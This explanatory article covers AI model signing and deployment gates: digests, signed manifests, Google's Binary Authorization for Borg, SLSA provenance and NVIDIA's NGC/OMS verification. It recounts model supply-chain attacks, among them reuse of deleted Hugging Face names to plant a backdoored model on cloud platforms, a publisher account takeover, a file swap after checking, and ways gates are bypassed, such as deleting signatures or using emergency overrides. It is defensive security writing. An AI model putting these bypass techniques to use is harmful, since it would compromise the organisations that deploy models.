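# Signed model registries and deployment checks that refuse unsigned AI models

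## What a deployment signature check does

A deployment signature check is a test that a computer system runs on an AI model before starting it. The system looks for a digital signature on the model's files, checks whether the files have changed since they were signed, and confirms that the signer is on the organisation's list of trusted signers. If the model fails, the system does not run it. Software companies have signed ordinary programs for decades, a practice known as code signing, but signing AI models is more recent. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), reports that NVIDIA's NGC catalogue was the first major model hub to offer signed models at scale, starting in March 2025.

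A model is stored as a directory of files. The biggest hold the weights, which are the numbers that training produced. Others hold settings, the tokeniser that cuts text into pieces the model can process, and sometimes program code. Nobody can tell that something is wrong with the weights by looking at them. Google calls a model "an uninspectable collection of weights" in the post that launched version 1.0 of an open-source library for signing models. An organisation that wants to know what it is running therefore has to find out where the files came from and whether anyone has changed them since.

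### One model, from training to server

An insurer might train a model to sort incoming claims. The training job writes the finished files to shared storage, and a script copies them to a model registry, which stores versions of models with their metadata and serves them to the machines that run them. Some weeks later, a server downloads version 3, saves it to its own disk, loads it into memory and starts sorting claims. Many real chains are longer. In one that Google describes, one team trains a large general model, a second adapts it to a task and a third builds it into an application. The teams may work at different companies, with a model hub (a registry that many publishers share) between one stage and the next.

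A model's bytes can change at every stage between the end of training and loading. An insider with access to the training storage can edit the weights before the upload, which is why CoSAI wants producers to sign as early as possible and not only at publication. Someone can swap the files during the upload. An attacker can break into the registry or the publisher's account. Until the server loads the model, any other program that can write to the server's disk can change the copy stored there.

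Registries do get breached. In July 2026 intruders entered part of the production systems of Hugging Face, the best-known public model hub. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models. Taking over a publisher's account may be much easier. Antipov (2026), in *Google, NVIDIA и Intel используют инструменты с Kokoro*, reports on an experiment with Kokoro-82M, a text-to-speech model with more than 180 million downloads. Its publisher had let a web domain lapse. A team under the researcher Alon Hertz registered the domain and used the ordinary password-recovery procedure to take over the publisher's Hugging Face account. The team did not upload an altered model, but if it had, users would have seen an official update from the usual place.

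### Digests, keys and signatures

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes. SHA-256, a common method, produces a digest of 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing one letter produces a very different digest. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, for example, while the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same digest as the first, so someone who has the right digest can check a download of several hundred gigabytes by recomputing its digest and comparing the two.

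A digest stored in the registry next to the model is unreliable, because whoever replaces the model can replace the digest too. Signatures address this problem. The signer generates a private key, which stays secret and can produce signatures, and a matching public key, which anyone may have and which can only check them.

A toy version of RSA, one of the older signature methods, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the public key is the pair (3, 33), the private key is 7 and the model's digest is 4. The signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, anyone can compute 16³ = 4,096, divide by 33 and find the remainder 4, which matches the digest. If an attacker alters the model so that its digest becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the check fails. Making a new signature for 5 requires the private key. Anyone can work out the private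 key in this example by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real RSA keys use numbers of about 600 digits or more, which nobody has found a practical way to factor.

Other methods use different arithmetic but follow the same steps in the same order. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, describes how Sigstore hashes the content to a short digest and then signs the digest. Sigstore is a free signing service that ties short-lived keys to a login identity.

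### Manifests and attestations

Since a model is many files, the signer signs a list of them. This list, the manifest, gives each file's name and digest. For the insurer's model it might look like this, with the digests invented and cut short:

| File | Digest |
|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 71c0… |
| config.json | e48a… |
| tokenizer.json | 05bd… |

CoSAI recommends signing one manifest rather than signing each file separately. If the insurer signed the files one by one, an attacker could pair the weights of version 3 with the settings of version 2, and every signature would still be valid. Listing a digest for each file in the manifest also lets a machine compute the digests in parallel and a server check only the files it will use. OMS, the open format that CoSAI recommends and NVIDIA uses, takes this approach.

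A signature protects only the files covered by the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and metadata files that accompany the weights. Publishers commonly sign the weights or the packaged program but treat these other files as editable, and in that setting signing did not protect the model's behaviour. Signing the whole release and verifying all of it before use prevents the attack, but the paper notes that open model hubs rarely do this. Extra files pose a similar problem, so a careful check refuses any file not listed in the manifest.

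An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact, which is a file or set of files that people store, sign and deploy as a unit. The simplest attestation gives a model's digest. Others record how someone made the model or some property of it, such as "the model with digest 71c0… scored 94% on the claims test set, as attested by the evaluation team". The signature shows who vouched for the 94% figure, but it does not prove that the figure is true. If the figure turns out to be false, the insurer knows whose statements to stop believing.

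### The rule

With these pieces the check comes down to four conditions. Deploy the model only if:

1. the digest of every file matches the signed manifest;
2. the signature on the manifest verifies with the signer's public key;
3. that signer is on the allowed list for this particular service;
4. the model meets the other conditions in the organisation's policy.

An attacker can get past a check that omits any one of these conditions. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording how models came about, considers a malicious hub that serves a model with a genuine signature from a different model. Only comparing digests reveals the mismatch. Without the second condition, an attacker can rewrite the manifest to match the altered files. The third is necessary because anyone can generate a key pair and sign anything with it.

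The fourth is a catch-all for other rules, such as CoSAI's example of a ban on models in the pickle format. Pickle is a way of saving Python objects, and a pickle file can run arbitrary code as soon as a program opens it. A policy may also need to set a minimum version, because an old model with a known fault still has a valid signature.

CoSAI puts the check of the signer's identity before the file comparison. This order seems sensible for speed alone, because looking up a signer is much faster than hashing hundreds of gigabytes.

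| Model that arrives | What the check finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | No signed manifest, so nothing to compare the files with | Refuse |
| Altered after signing | A digest differs from the manifest; if the attacker rewrote the manifest as well, the signature fails | Refuse |
| Signed by a stranger | Digests and signature are good, but the signer is not on the list | Refuse |
| Signed by an approved signer, unaltered | Conditions 1 to 3 hold | Deploy, if condition 4 holds too |

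Careless set-ups are most likely to let in the stranger's model. The verification tool reports a valid signature, and somebody takes that for approval.

### What a pass establishes

Integrity, authenticity and authorisation are separate properties. Integrity means that nobody has altered the files since they were signed. Authenticity concerns who signed them, and it depends on knowing whose public key is being used. Authorisation means that the signer's models may run in a particular environment. For example, the insurer's research group might sign its models properly with a genuine key, but the allowed list could still let them run on a test server and not on customers' claims.

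A signature check does not show that a model behaves well. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training process and the data. Google says users can trust a signed model only if the training infrastructure has not been compromised.

In the Kokoro experiment, Antipov reports, Hertz's team needed 87 seconds on an ordinary gaming graphics card to change the model's weights so that it spoke words that differed from the text it was given. The program code and configuration stayed the same. A signature check would catch such an edit only if someone made it after the signing, because the digest of the weights file would change. If the edit came before the signing, the signature would cover the edited weights and the model would pass.

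### Where the check runs

A deployment gate is a check that allows or refuses an artefact when someone tries to run it. Many organisations would put theirs in Kubernetes, widely used software that starts and supervises programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. Kubernetes runs programs in containers, each of which bundles a program with the files it needs. The smallest unit it starts is a pod, which is one or more containers that run together. To start a pod, a person or a program sends the cluster's control system a written description with the containers' names and settings. The control system accepts or rejects this request in a step called admission control, before anything starts. An organisation can attach its own signature check to this step. The control system then forwards each description to the check and waits for it to approve or reject the pod.

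This is a convenient place for a check because every request has to go through it. But a description holds names and settings, and a pod may not download the model itself until later. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that publishers have begun to sign their models, but that enforcement on the serving side's download path "remains manual".

Suppose the insurer's description asks for "claims-model:latest", a mutable name that the registry can later attach to different bytes. If the gate verifies "latest" at noon and the server fetches "latest" again a minute later, the server may get a model the gate never checked. A reference by digest, such as "claims-model@sha256:71c0…", always refers to the same bytes. A sound gate therefore looks up the digest once and makes the server use that digest from then on.

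Sometimes the gate cannot complete the check, for example because the machine that holds the public keys is down. A gate that allows the deployment anyway fails open, and one that refuses it fails closed. Failing closed could leave the insurer unable to restart a crashed claims server, while failing open gives an attacker a reason to disable the checking service first.

A file can change after it passes a check but before it is used, an interval called the check-then-use gap. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) shows that an attacker can exploit a gap of a few seconds. Hadad, who works at Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a flaw in the software kit for Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models. The kit checked that a storage location for uploads existed but not who owned it, so an upload could go to storage that an attacker controlled.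 Google's service read the file about 2.5 seconds after the upload, and in Hadad's test an automatic replacement was in place after 1.4 seconds. Google completed its fixes in April 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that Unit 42 saw no real attacks using the flaw.

A signature check on the customer's machine before the upload would have passed the good file and missed the swap. To catch it, the check would have had to examine the bytes that Google's service read. CoSAI therefore advises verifying a model right after download and, ideally, again just before loading it from disk into memory.

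### Model names that changed hands

Unit 42 showed in 2025 that a model's name is poor evidence of what the model is. Hugging Face identifies each model by its author and title, in the form Author/ModelName, and developers write that identifier into their code. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when an author deleted an account, anyone could register the author's name, create a model with the old title and wait for other people's software to fetch it.

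Deletion alone causes a visible failure, because requests for the model return an error until someone re-creates it. Transfers are worse because users see no interruption at any stage and have no particular reason to check. When an author moves a model to a new owner, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing code keeps working. If the old author then deletes the account and an attacker registers the same account name, the attacker's model takes precedence over the redirect.

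Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two commercial platforms. Google's Vertex AI offered models from Hugging Face for direct deployment and put a green tick on those Google had verified as deployable. Several of the ticked models came from author accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the account names and uploaded a model with a hidden program that opened a connection back to their own machines. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container it ran in, which had limited reach within Google's cloud. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them the permissions of the machine serving the model and therefore initial access to the customer's environment. They removed both backdoors after the demonstrations. A search of public code on GitHub found thousands of projects that referred to names open to re-registration.

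Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. This reduces the risk on one platform, though daily scans presumably leave gaps of some hours. Reused names have also turned up elsewhere on Hugging Face. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of the small applications people host there, counted 5,069 deletions in 30 days and found nine outside websites that still embedded a deleted application that an attacker could replace.

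The four-part rule would have stopped the attack on Vertex AI and Azure, though which part stopped it would have depended on how the attacker prepared the replacement model. An unsigned replacement fails because it has no signed manifest. If the attacker copies the original author's manifest and signature, the digests do not match the new files (condition 1). If the attacker signs the replacement with a new key, the first two conditions hold and only the allowed list can block it.

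That list must name a key or identity that does not transfer with the account. An entry that trusted whoever controls the Hugging Face name would have admitted the attacker. Kokoro suggests a subtler version of the same mistake. If a publisher signs through a login tied to an e-mail address whose domain later lapses, the domain's next owner may be able to sign as the publisher.

If nobody signed the original model, the rule refuses it along with the fake, and the organisation has to copy the original into its own registry, examine it and sign it there. Saraf and Balassiano recommend most of this anyway, advising organisations to scan and verify important models and then clone them to trusted storage. Their quicker remedy is to pin the model, which means writing the exact revision into the code next to the name. An attacker's re-created model would not contain that revision, so the download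 would fail. Pinning fixes the model's bytes but doesn't check who made them, and someone has to choose a new revision by hand for every update. A list of approved signers can let updates through without that step, but it is reliable only while the signers keep control of their keys.

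## Google's Borg: only reviewed software may run under a service's identity

Keeping a signing key safe does not help if its owner is the attacker or if someone has taken over the owner's account. Google calls both insider risk, and one of its defences is a deployment gate called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB). Borg is Google's internal cluster manager, similar to Kubernetes. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Borg runs Search, Maps and YouTube and launches more than 4 billion containers a week.

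Google designed BAB for ordinary programs. In 2024 it described a plan to extend the approach to AI models, which is harder because training a model is much messier than building a program.

### From source code to a running job

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, sets out four steps that the company's software goes through by default:

1. **Code review.** An engineer proposes a change to the central repository that holds most of Google's source code. At least one other engineer has to approve it, and so do the owners of the system it affects. Code from outside the company often gets less scrutiny than this.
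2. **Build.** A locked-down build system, which the engineers cannot tamper with, turns the source code into a program. It also produces provenance, a signed record of the sources, the other software that went into the build, the build settings and the digest of each resulting file.
3. **Container.** The program goes into a container image, the package from which a container starts. Someone then submits the image to Borg as a job, together with settings such as command-line flags.
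4. **Service identity.** The job runs under the identity of a service, for example one that stores photos. Other services look at this identity when they decide whether to hand over data.

A job proves its identity with a certificate issued by Borg's central controller, Borg Prime. Google's services use these certificates to authenticate one another through the Application Layer Transport Security (ALTS) protocol.

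Before issuing a certificate to a new job, Borg Prime queries BAB, which compares the job with the policy for the identity it would run under. If the job complies, Borg Prime grants the certificate and Borg starts the job. Otherwise, Borg refuses to start it, even if the person who submitted it is authorized to deploy jobs for that service. A program that got onto a Borg machine by another route should be of limited use to an attacker, because without a certificate it cannot authenticate to the services that hold the data.

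Google announced Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) in December 2019 as a move from job identity to code identity. Before, if the photo service had access to a database, any employee who could run a job under the service's name could get the same access. With BAB, only specific reviewed code can run under that name, and none of those employees can change the code alone.

### The service-specific policy

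The owners of each service write its policy when they set the service up on Borg. The policy is itself code, so changing it requires a review like any other change. By default it has three requirements:

- The code must be auditable, meaning that Google can trace the image back to human-readable source through the provenance. Google keeps that source for at least 18 months, even if nobody ever submitted it to the main repository.
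- The code must be submitted, meaning that the build used a specified location in the repository. Submission generally implies that someone has reviewed the code.
- The configuration must be submitted too, so nobody can alter a flag at deployment without review.

Suppose an engineer who runs the photo service wants to copy users' photos to an outside server:

| What the engineer tries | What happens under the default policy |
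|---|---|
| Deploys a program built on a laptop | BAB rejects it, because it has no provenance from the build system |
| Uses the official build system on unreviewed code | BAB rejects it, because the code is not submitted |
| Deploys the approved program with a different flag | BAB rejects it, because the new flag is not in the submitted configuration |
| Relaxes the policy first | A second engineer has to approve the change |
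| Persuades a colleague to approve the malicious code | The job runs |
| Uses the emergency override | The job runs, and two teams get a notification |

In the book chapter *Deploying Code*, Google engineers Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues acknowledge that code review does not stop two insiders working together, or an outsider who has taken over several accounts.

Some services don't use the default policy. Those with no access to sensitive data may require only auditability or turn BAB off entirely. In rare cases, other services get an approved exception. This seems a reasonable way to save effort, although it relies on Google knowing which services can reach sensitive data.

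BAB's policies check the contents of the provenance as well as its signature, which makes key management much simpler. Suppose a company has 50 services and wants each to run only code from its own repository. Spradlin and colleagues explain that with plain signatures, the company would need a key for each repository, and the build system would have to choose the right one every time, which is difficult to verify. With provenance, the build system can sign everything with one key and record where the code came from, and each service's policy lists the repositories it accepts. The insurer could do the same. Its training platform would sign every model with one key and record which training job produced it, and the claims service would accept only models from the claims job.

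The policy has to cover everything an untrusted person could influence. GCC, a widely used compiler, has a -D option that can redefine names in a program and completely change what the program does. If engineers can choose their own compiler options, someone could compile approved source code with a hostile -D option and get a malicious program with genuine provenance. Either the build system has to restrict the options or the gate has to check them.

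### Jobs that are already running

Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) runs a second check on running jobs at least once a day, because a policy's owners may tighten it after a job has started. The check looks for jobs that no longer meet the current policy and jobs deployed through the emergency procedure.

The daily check notifies the service's owners, who are supposed to deal with the problem, but it does not stop the job. A non-compliant job could therefore run for up to a day before the check finds it, and then for as long as the owners take to respond. With an adequate justification, a service can occasionally opt out of the blocking check, which leaves only the daily one.

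### The emergency override

Following the rules can sometimes prolong an outage. *Google系统架构解密* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2021), the Chinese edition of a Google book on secure and reliable systems, gives the example of a failed backend server. An engineer needs to reconfigure the frontend to send traffic elsewhere, but the change could take a long time to pass through the normal release process. BAB itself can also fail, and without a way round it, nobody could deploy a repair for anything else that was broken. In effect, BAB fails closed, meaning that it blocks deployments when it is down, but an engineer can override it manually.

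If an engineer sets an emergency flag on the deployment request and writes a justification, Borg can run code that nobody has reviewed or built in the approved way. Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) logs the job's details, the justification and a reference to a snapshot of the code. It also notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service identity.

An attacker with a stolen account can also set the flag, and can probably think of a plausible justification. Spradlin and colleagues list among their threats an adversary who uses the emergency procedure to deploy an altered program that steals customers' credentials. Their answer is sufficient logging and auditing, but after an override these can only report misuse rather than prevent it, because they take effect after the program has started. Stealing credentials may take only minutes.

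Adkins and colleagues want emergency deployments to be rare and each one to trigger an alert and a prompt audit. If a team uses the override ten times a day to get around a slow release process, people will probably stop looking closely at the alerts.

Google has tried to make the override less dangerous in at least one AI system. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models on sensitive data from people's phones. BAB controls the service's underlying software supply chain, and the design also prevents staff from reading user data, even in an emergency. The general-purpose servers run in hardware-isolated, encrypted memory, and administrators cannot open a command line on the machines that run the models.

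Google hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review the system. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, found strong protection against any single malicious insider. They also pointed out that the system depends on Borg Prime, which checks evidence of what software each server is running and then issues the signed tokens that let servers trust one another. Google as an organisation could make Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens to a modified server that copied user data elsewhere. The consultants thought some such power was unavoidable, since Google also designs the chips that process the data. Outsiders have to trust Google under BAB too, because it only protects Google from its employees.

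### The exception for machine learning

Google names two exceptions to code review before deployment, high-frequency data analysis and the iterative development of machine-learning code. It says that alternative controls, which it does not specify, compensate for the missing human review. The second exception is understandable, because a researcher may change a training script many times in a day and discard most of the results. But it lets code that produces models run without human review, and nobody can make up for that later by reading the weights.

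Even a fully reviewed training script would not establish where a model came from. BAB's provenance links a program to its source code, but a model also depends on its training data and on everything that happened during the training run. To cover these, Google turned to a framework that grew out of BAB.

### SLSA and the plan for models

In 2021 Google published the ideas behind BAB as Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), and soon afterwards gave the framework to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. SLSA arranges its requirements in levels, so an organisation can start with basic provenance and work up to provenance that is very hard to forge.

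The Kubernetes project signs the container images it releases, but as Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) explains, the signature shows only that an image went through the official release process. SLSA provenance can also show the image's source and how it was built. To check it, a user has to know the right builder, signing identity and repository for every project, and few people bother.

*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reported that Google was adopting SLSA to sign provenance for its models. The signed document would tie each model to the service account (an account for an application, not a person) that trained it. Google could then verify all its models against the signing keys it expected, and an insider could not overwrite a model's weights without detection.

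For example, if the account "claims-training" produced the insurer's model, an engineer who retrained a copy under another account could not pass it off as the original. But the binding establishes only which account did the training, so someone who could feed bad data into a legitimate run would get a bad model with a valid signature.

Ruling that out requires a trustworthy record of everything that went into the run. At SLSA's higher levels, the system that writes the provenance must be outside the control of the person who starts the build. For ordinary software, a company can put the build in a sandbox, a sealed environment that gives it only the inputs it has declared. Chaudhuri and colleagues give several reasons why this is difficult for training:

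- Training often needs specialised chips, which make the usual sandboxing techniques harder to apply.
- It may consist of improvised steps spread over several systems, with no central script that records them.
- Restarting a long run is expensive, so many training libraries let engineers add new data or code while it is in progress. Each of these routes is another way in for an unrecorded input.

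The paper describes two ways to record inputs without a full sandbox. The libraries that load data and save models could log what they read and write, but they would miss any program that accessed the files another way. Google could instead use log harvesting, which mines the low-level logs that record every file access. Those logs are complete, but it is often hard to work out which model a file access belongs to. Google was exploring log harvesting at the time.

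Long training runs also save checkpoints, intermediate copies of the model that let training resume after an interruption. An attacker who replaced a checkpoint could corrupt the final model before anyone signed it. Google's open-source signing library can sign checkpoints, but in 2024 it did not do so by default because the files are huge and signing them causes delays.

Later accounts describe more progress outside Google's own systems than inside them. In April 2025 Google released the first stable version of the signing library with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's public hub for models and datasets, which automatically signs each uploaded model and includes the uploader's Kaggle identity in the signature. This helps people who download models, but it is weaker than the 2024 plan because the uploader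 may not have trained the model.

Less information is available about Google's internal models. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) attributes the integrity of those models to the company's infrastructure security, its software development process and BAB. Its account of these protections does not mention binding models to service accounts. Google may well have carried out the plan without publicizing it, but it is unclear whether its servers now refuse a model that lacks signed provenance.

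### The version Google sells

Google Cloud sells a related service called Binary Authorization. According to Packt's *Understanding Binary Authorization concepts*, it works on Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's hosted version of Kubernetes, and on Cloud Run, a simpler service for running containers. It follows an open specification called Kritis.

Each stage of the customer's release process signs an attestation about the container image with its own key. The build system might attest that it built the image, a scanner might attest that it found no serious vulnerabilities, and the testing team might attest that the image passed its tests. When someone deploys the image, the service verifies these attestations and blocks the deployment if a required one is missing. An attacker who takes over the scanner still needs the other two attestations. Lees and Chuvakin suggest that customers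 begin by requiring only the build system's attestation, which keeps out images that developers built on their own machines. This requirement does not help if the attacker controls the build system, as in the SolarWinds attack.

The service also has a dry-run mode, which logs what it would have blocked but lets everything run. Google started in this mode and found that its operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. It now normally enforces the policy on new projects from the start, after a brief trial to catch mistakes in the rules. A longer dry run still makes sense for existing systems, since sudden enforcement could block software that a business depends on.

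Like BAB, the commercial service has an emergency override, and Spradlin and colleagues advise customers to watch the cluster's audit log for uses of the override. The service checks only container images, so it covers the insurer's claims model if the insurer packs the weights into the image, but not if the container downloads them after starting.

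## NVIDIA's NGC catalogue: how a model is signed

A signature on the model's own files can go with them to any machine that uses them, so it covers even weights that a container downloads after it starts. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, signs models this way in NGC, its online catalogue of models, containers and other software. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes there since March 2025. An undated NVIDIA security white paper says only that the company has started signing models and eventually wants to sign all of them, perhaps because the paper is older. Customers can check whether a particular model is signed by looking for a "Signed" badge on its catalogue page.

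NVIDIA signs each model just before publishing it, so if an insider had altered a model between training and signing, the signature would cover the altered version. The signature shows that NVIDIA published the files, but not who trained the model. One of the signed models is Llama 3.1, which Meta developed, so customers have to trust NVIDIA to have obtained the right files from Meta.

### From file digests to a signature file

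NVIDIA developed the OMS format with Google, HiddenLayer and others. Suppose the insurer uses it for the three files of its claims model. The signing tool works from the inside out:

1. It computes a digest of each file, using SHA-256 unless the signer chooses another method.
2. It lists the file names and digests in a manifest. From the file digests it also computes a root digest, a single fingerprint for the whole model.
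3. It writes an in-toto statement. In-toto is an open format for statements about software, each with a subject (what the statement is about) and a predicate (what it asserts). Here the subject is the model, identified by its root digest, and the predicate contains the manifest.
4. It signs the statement and puts the statement and signature together in a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE). The signature also covers a label for the type of content, so nobody can pass off the signed bytes as another kind of document.
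5. It adds the material needed to check the signature, such as a certificate, which links a public key to a named owner. The envelope and this material make up a Sigstore bundle.
6. It saves the bundle as a detached signature, a separate file that leaves the model's own files unchanged.

With invented digests, the insurer's signature file would contain roughly this:

```
Sigstore bundle (claims-model.sig)
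  certificate: Insurer Ltd
  DSSE envelope
    signature: 9d3e…
    in-toto statement
      subject: claims-model, root digest b6f2…
      predicate:
        weights.safetensors   71c0…
        config.json           e48a…
        tokenizer.json        05bd…
        method: whole files, SHA-256
        ignored: .git, .gitattributes, .github, .gitignore
```

A Sigstore bundle does not require the Sigstore service. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists company certificates, self-signed certificates and plain keys as alternatives. NVIDIA uses a certificate. According to Sigstore's *model_signing*, every method uses the same layers, and only the material for checking the signature differs.

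According to CoSAI, the signature is a separate file because putting it inside the model would mean adapting every model format, and new formats keep appearing. But a separate file is easy to lose or delete.

An early experimental version of the format made each file a separate subject instead of using a single root digest. Maruseac warned that a verifier that looked up one file at a time could then miss a deleted file, a renamed file or two files with swapped names. For example, if someone deleted the insurer's tokeniser, the two remaining files would still be on the list and would each pass.

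### What verification reports

The verification tool first checks the signature on the statement. If that is valid, it hashes the files on disk in the same way as the signer did and compares the results with the signed manifest. For the insurer's model, the possible outcomes are:

| Change since signing | What the tool finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three digests match | Succeeds |
| Someone alters one weight | weights.safetensors has the digest c9a4… instead of 71c0… | Fails |
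| Someone alters a weight and edits the manifest to match | The signature does not fit the edited statement | Fails |
| Someone adds loader.py | A file on disk is not in the manifest | Fails by default |
| Someone removes tokenizer.json | A file in the manifest is not on disk | Fails |
| Someone deletes the signature file | There is nothing to check | Stops with an error |

In *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), Red Hat signed a small IBM model, deleted its config.json and ran the check again, which failed with the message "Signature mismatch". The message is a little misleading, because the signature was still good and only the files had changed. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 of the tool added details of what caused the mismatch.

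Deleting the signature is the easiest attack in the table. It requires no key, and the model loads and runs as before. A script that verifies a model only when it finds a signature file would accept the unsigned model, so a gate has to treat a missing signature as a failure.

### Files that the signature does not cover

By default, verification fails if the model's folder contains a file that isn't listed in the manifest. Since version 1.1.0, the customer can turn this off with `--ignore_unsigned_files`, which checks only the files in the manifest. This is useful if, for example, a server writes temporary files into the folder. But some loading programs look for weights under several file names and take the first they find, so they could load an added file instead of the signed weights. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, a guide to signed folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents,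 recommends the strict setting for production unless there is a documented reason to allow extra files.

Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* shows that the tool ignores four items related to the version-control program Git by default: .git, .github, .gitattributes and .gitignore. A model server has no reason to read these. The signer can also create exceptions by adding other paths to ignore, and ignoring a folder means ignoring everything in it.

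Since version 1.1.0, the tool has recorded ignored paths in the signature and automatically skipped them when the customer verifies the model. This list is part of the signed statement, so an attacker without the key cannot add to it, but the customer may not know it exists. Suppose the insurer's data team excludes a "scripts" folder because its contents change every week. If an attacker edits a script in that folder, the manifest stays the same and the customer still sees "Verification succeeded". A stricter gate would reject any model whose signature lists an ignored path that the customer has not approved.

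Bean (2025), in *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, proposed adding signature and attestation files to the default exceptions. If the insurer ran a new security scan a month after signing, it might want to add the result to an attestation file in the model's folder. If the manifest covered that file, the addition would break the signature on the whole model.

The drawback is that the signature would no longer reveal that an attestation had been deleted. The user ralphbean accepts this in *OMS model signature and other attestations* and expects customers to list in their own policies the attestations they require. In April 2026 the project put the change on hold while it worked out a general approach to exclusions.

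### The customer's steps

To verify a model from NGC, a customer has to:

1. install the open-source signing tool, preferably checking the digest of the package in case it is a fake;
2. download the model and, with a separate command, its signature;
3. download NVIDIA's public certificate;
4. run the verification command on the model's folder, giving it the signature and the certificate.

The command in the launch post leaves out the word "certificate", which selects the verification method. Without it, the tool defaults to Sigstore verification, which requires a login identity. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* gives the full command.

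A customer can stop halfway through step 2, after downloading the model, and have a working model without its signature.

The procedure is longer for NIM, NVIDIA's ready-made containers for running models. A NIM container downloads its own model files, so the customer first has to find out which ones it uses. To do this, the customer lists the container's profiles, picks out a 64-character identifier and looks it up in a file inside the container to find the version, which is "bf16-tool-calling-fix" in NVIDIA's example. The customer then downloads the model, signature and certificate as before.

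These steps verify a fresh copy of the model in a new folder, while the container fetches a separate copy. The two should be identical, but the check does not examine the bytes that the container loads. To ensure that the container uses the verified copy, the customer would have to make it load the model from the verified folder and prevent anyone from changing that folder afterwards.

NIM also automatically compares the checksums of its downloads with expected values. A checksum is a value computed from a file to detect changes. The comparison catches damaged or incomplete downloads, but it would catch an attacker's changes only if the expected values came from somewhere the attacker could not change, such as a container image that the customer had verified using NVIDIA's signature. NVIDIA describes the checksum test as separate from signature verification, so passing it does not show that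 NIM has checked a signature.

### A certificate from the same service

NGC supplies the model, the signature and the certificate used in step 3. An intruder who took control of the service could alter a model, sign it with a new key pair and replace NVIDIA's certificate with one for the new key. A customer following the four steps for the first time would download all three and see "Verification succeeded", because the check establishes only that they match one another.

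Verification still has some value in this set-up. It reveals later changes to the copy on the customer's disks, and it would reveal tampering by an intruder who could write to NGC's model storage but could not replace the certificate. Customers can also use it to check a copy they got elsewhere, such as from a colleague or a mirror site.

A better approach is to obtain the certificate once and confirm it by another route. The tool can display a certificate's fingerprint, which the insurer could compare with one that its contact at NVIDIA reads out over the phone. The insurer would then store the certificate with the gate's settings and never download it during a check. The intruder's model would fail a check that used the stored certificate. If NVIDIA changed its certificate, its genuine models would also fail until someone at the insurer confirmed the new one.

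Another option is a certificate authority, an outside organisation that checks who someone is before issuing a certificate. Norway's national library uses one for its own models. According to Nasjonalbiblioteket's *Verify*, a Greek academic authority has confirmed the library's identity. But the library also supplies the script that customers run to check the files, so an intruder on its website could presumably tamper with the script instead.

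### The badge and the refusal

NVIDIA signs the models but leaves it to the customer to block unsigned or altered ones. An ordinary model server does not look for signatures and will load whatever files are in the folder.

On the catalogue's page for a software kit, the *NGC Python SDK*, NVIDIA explains beside a badge that a digital signature verifies that the item has not changed since it was signed. But a badge on a web page cannot show anything about the copy on a customer's disk, and an intruder who controlled the page could display the badge next to an altered model.

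The customer's own machines therefore have to do the refusing. Suppose the insurer uses Llama 3.1 from NGC to summarise letters from claimants. The simplest gate is one command in the script that starts the server:

```
model_signing verify certificate ./llama-3.1 \
  --signature llama.sig \
  --certificate_chain saved-cert.pem && start-server
```

The `&&` starts the server only if the verification command exits with code zero, the usual signal for success. If a file has changed or the signature is missing, the server stays off, so this gate fails closed. However, anyone who can edit the script can delete the check.

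The gate also works only if the tool reports failures correctly. In version 1.0, the first stable release, the command could report that verification had passed when it had failed, and return the exit code for success. With that version, the insurer's script would have started the server with an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. It would be sensible to test a gate with a model that should fail, and to repeat the test after every update.

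Even when the tool works properly, this script accepts any model NVIDIA has signed, including old releases with known faults, because the command does not specify which model or version the insurer wanted.

To prevent this, the insurer can record the root digest of the version it approved and compare that as well. Securesign's *Model Transparency*, a variant of the signing tool, has a command that prints the digest.

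### How far signing has spread

Several other publishers and vendors have adopted model signing. IBM signs its Granite models using a login identity instead of a long-lived key. Red Hat's *Release Notes* list AI model signing and verification as a technology preview in its signing product, meaning the feature is still on trial.

Google's Kaggle has tried a design in which the hub automatically signs each upload, verifies the signature and displays the result. Users can repeat the verification themselves. OpenSSF describes OMS as integrated into Kaggle but also calls the work a prototype and an experiment, so it is unclear how many of Kaggle's models have signatures.

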